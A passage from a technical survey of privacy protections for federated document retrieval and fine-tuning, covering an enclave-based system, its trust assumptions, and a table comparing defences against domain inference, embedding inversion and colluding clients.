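*Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (Stripelis, Foley and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an enclave to answer questions using several organisations' private documents. The enclave sends each question to all approved clients, which search their own collections and return their eight best passages. It merges the results and gives them to a language model. The server's operator sees neither the question nor the passages, but every client sees the question. In one version, the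 enclave also consults an outside model, whose provider must receive at least the question.

With four clients, answering a question took 25 to 48 seconds on average. Most of the slower times came from running a small language model on an ordinary processor. The fastest version used a much larger model on a protected graphics processor. Stripelis and colleagues did not time the same system without protection, so these figures do not show how much time the enclave adds. A FedDCA search generates no text, so it should be much faster.

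The clients have to trust the chip's maker, the attestation system and the program inside the enclave. Stripelis and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly, and they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory use. One such attack, Foreshadow, which they cite, extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX enclaves in 2018.

For FedDCA, an enclave could receive the centroids, select among them and search the public dataset. It should encrypt the chosen records before returning them, and avoid fetching them one by one from storage that the operator can watch. The LoRA updates also need protection, because the operator could otherwise try to infer the domain from them.

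### The defences compared

The table assumes FedDCA's default scale, except for ConjFormer, which protects activations.

| Defence | Domain inference | Inversion | A colluding client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret rotation | Weak, because the server can group clients and label the groups | Blocks standard attacks until the server has anchor pairs | Can reveal the rotation and expose everyone |
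| Separate rotations with noisy reference vectors | Weak if the server aligns clients well enough to group them | Promising on face images, untested on text | Lets the server estimate the other rotations |
| ConjFormer | Untested | Strong against the attacks tried, which used no known texts | No direct access to another client's key if each client has its own |
| STEER | Weak, because vectors lie in the server's space | Wording is harder to recover, but topics remain | Not needed to read the topic |
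| Eguard | Untested, and probably weak when the task depends on the topic | Strong against the attacks tried | Can supply the network for domain tests |
| Homomorphic encryption | Strong only if record requests and similarities stay hidden | Strong while the key stays secret | Can expose everyone if all clients share the key |
| Protected hardware | Strong against the operator if the hardware holds and the output stays hidden | Strong under the same conditions | Learns only what the protocol sends it |
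| Record-level noise | Weak | Strong for single texts, but ruins the search | Cannot remove another client's noise |
| Client-level noise | Strong, but ruins the search | Strong, but ruins the search | Cannot remove another client's noise |
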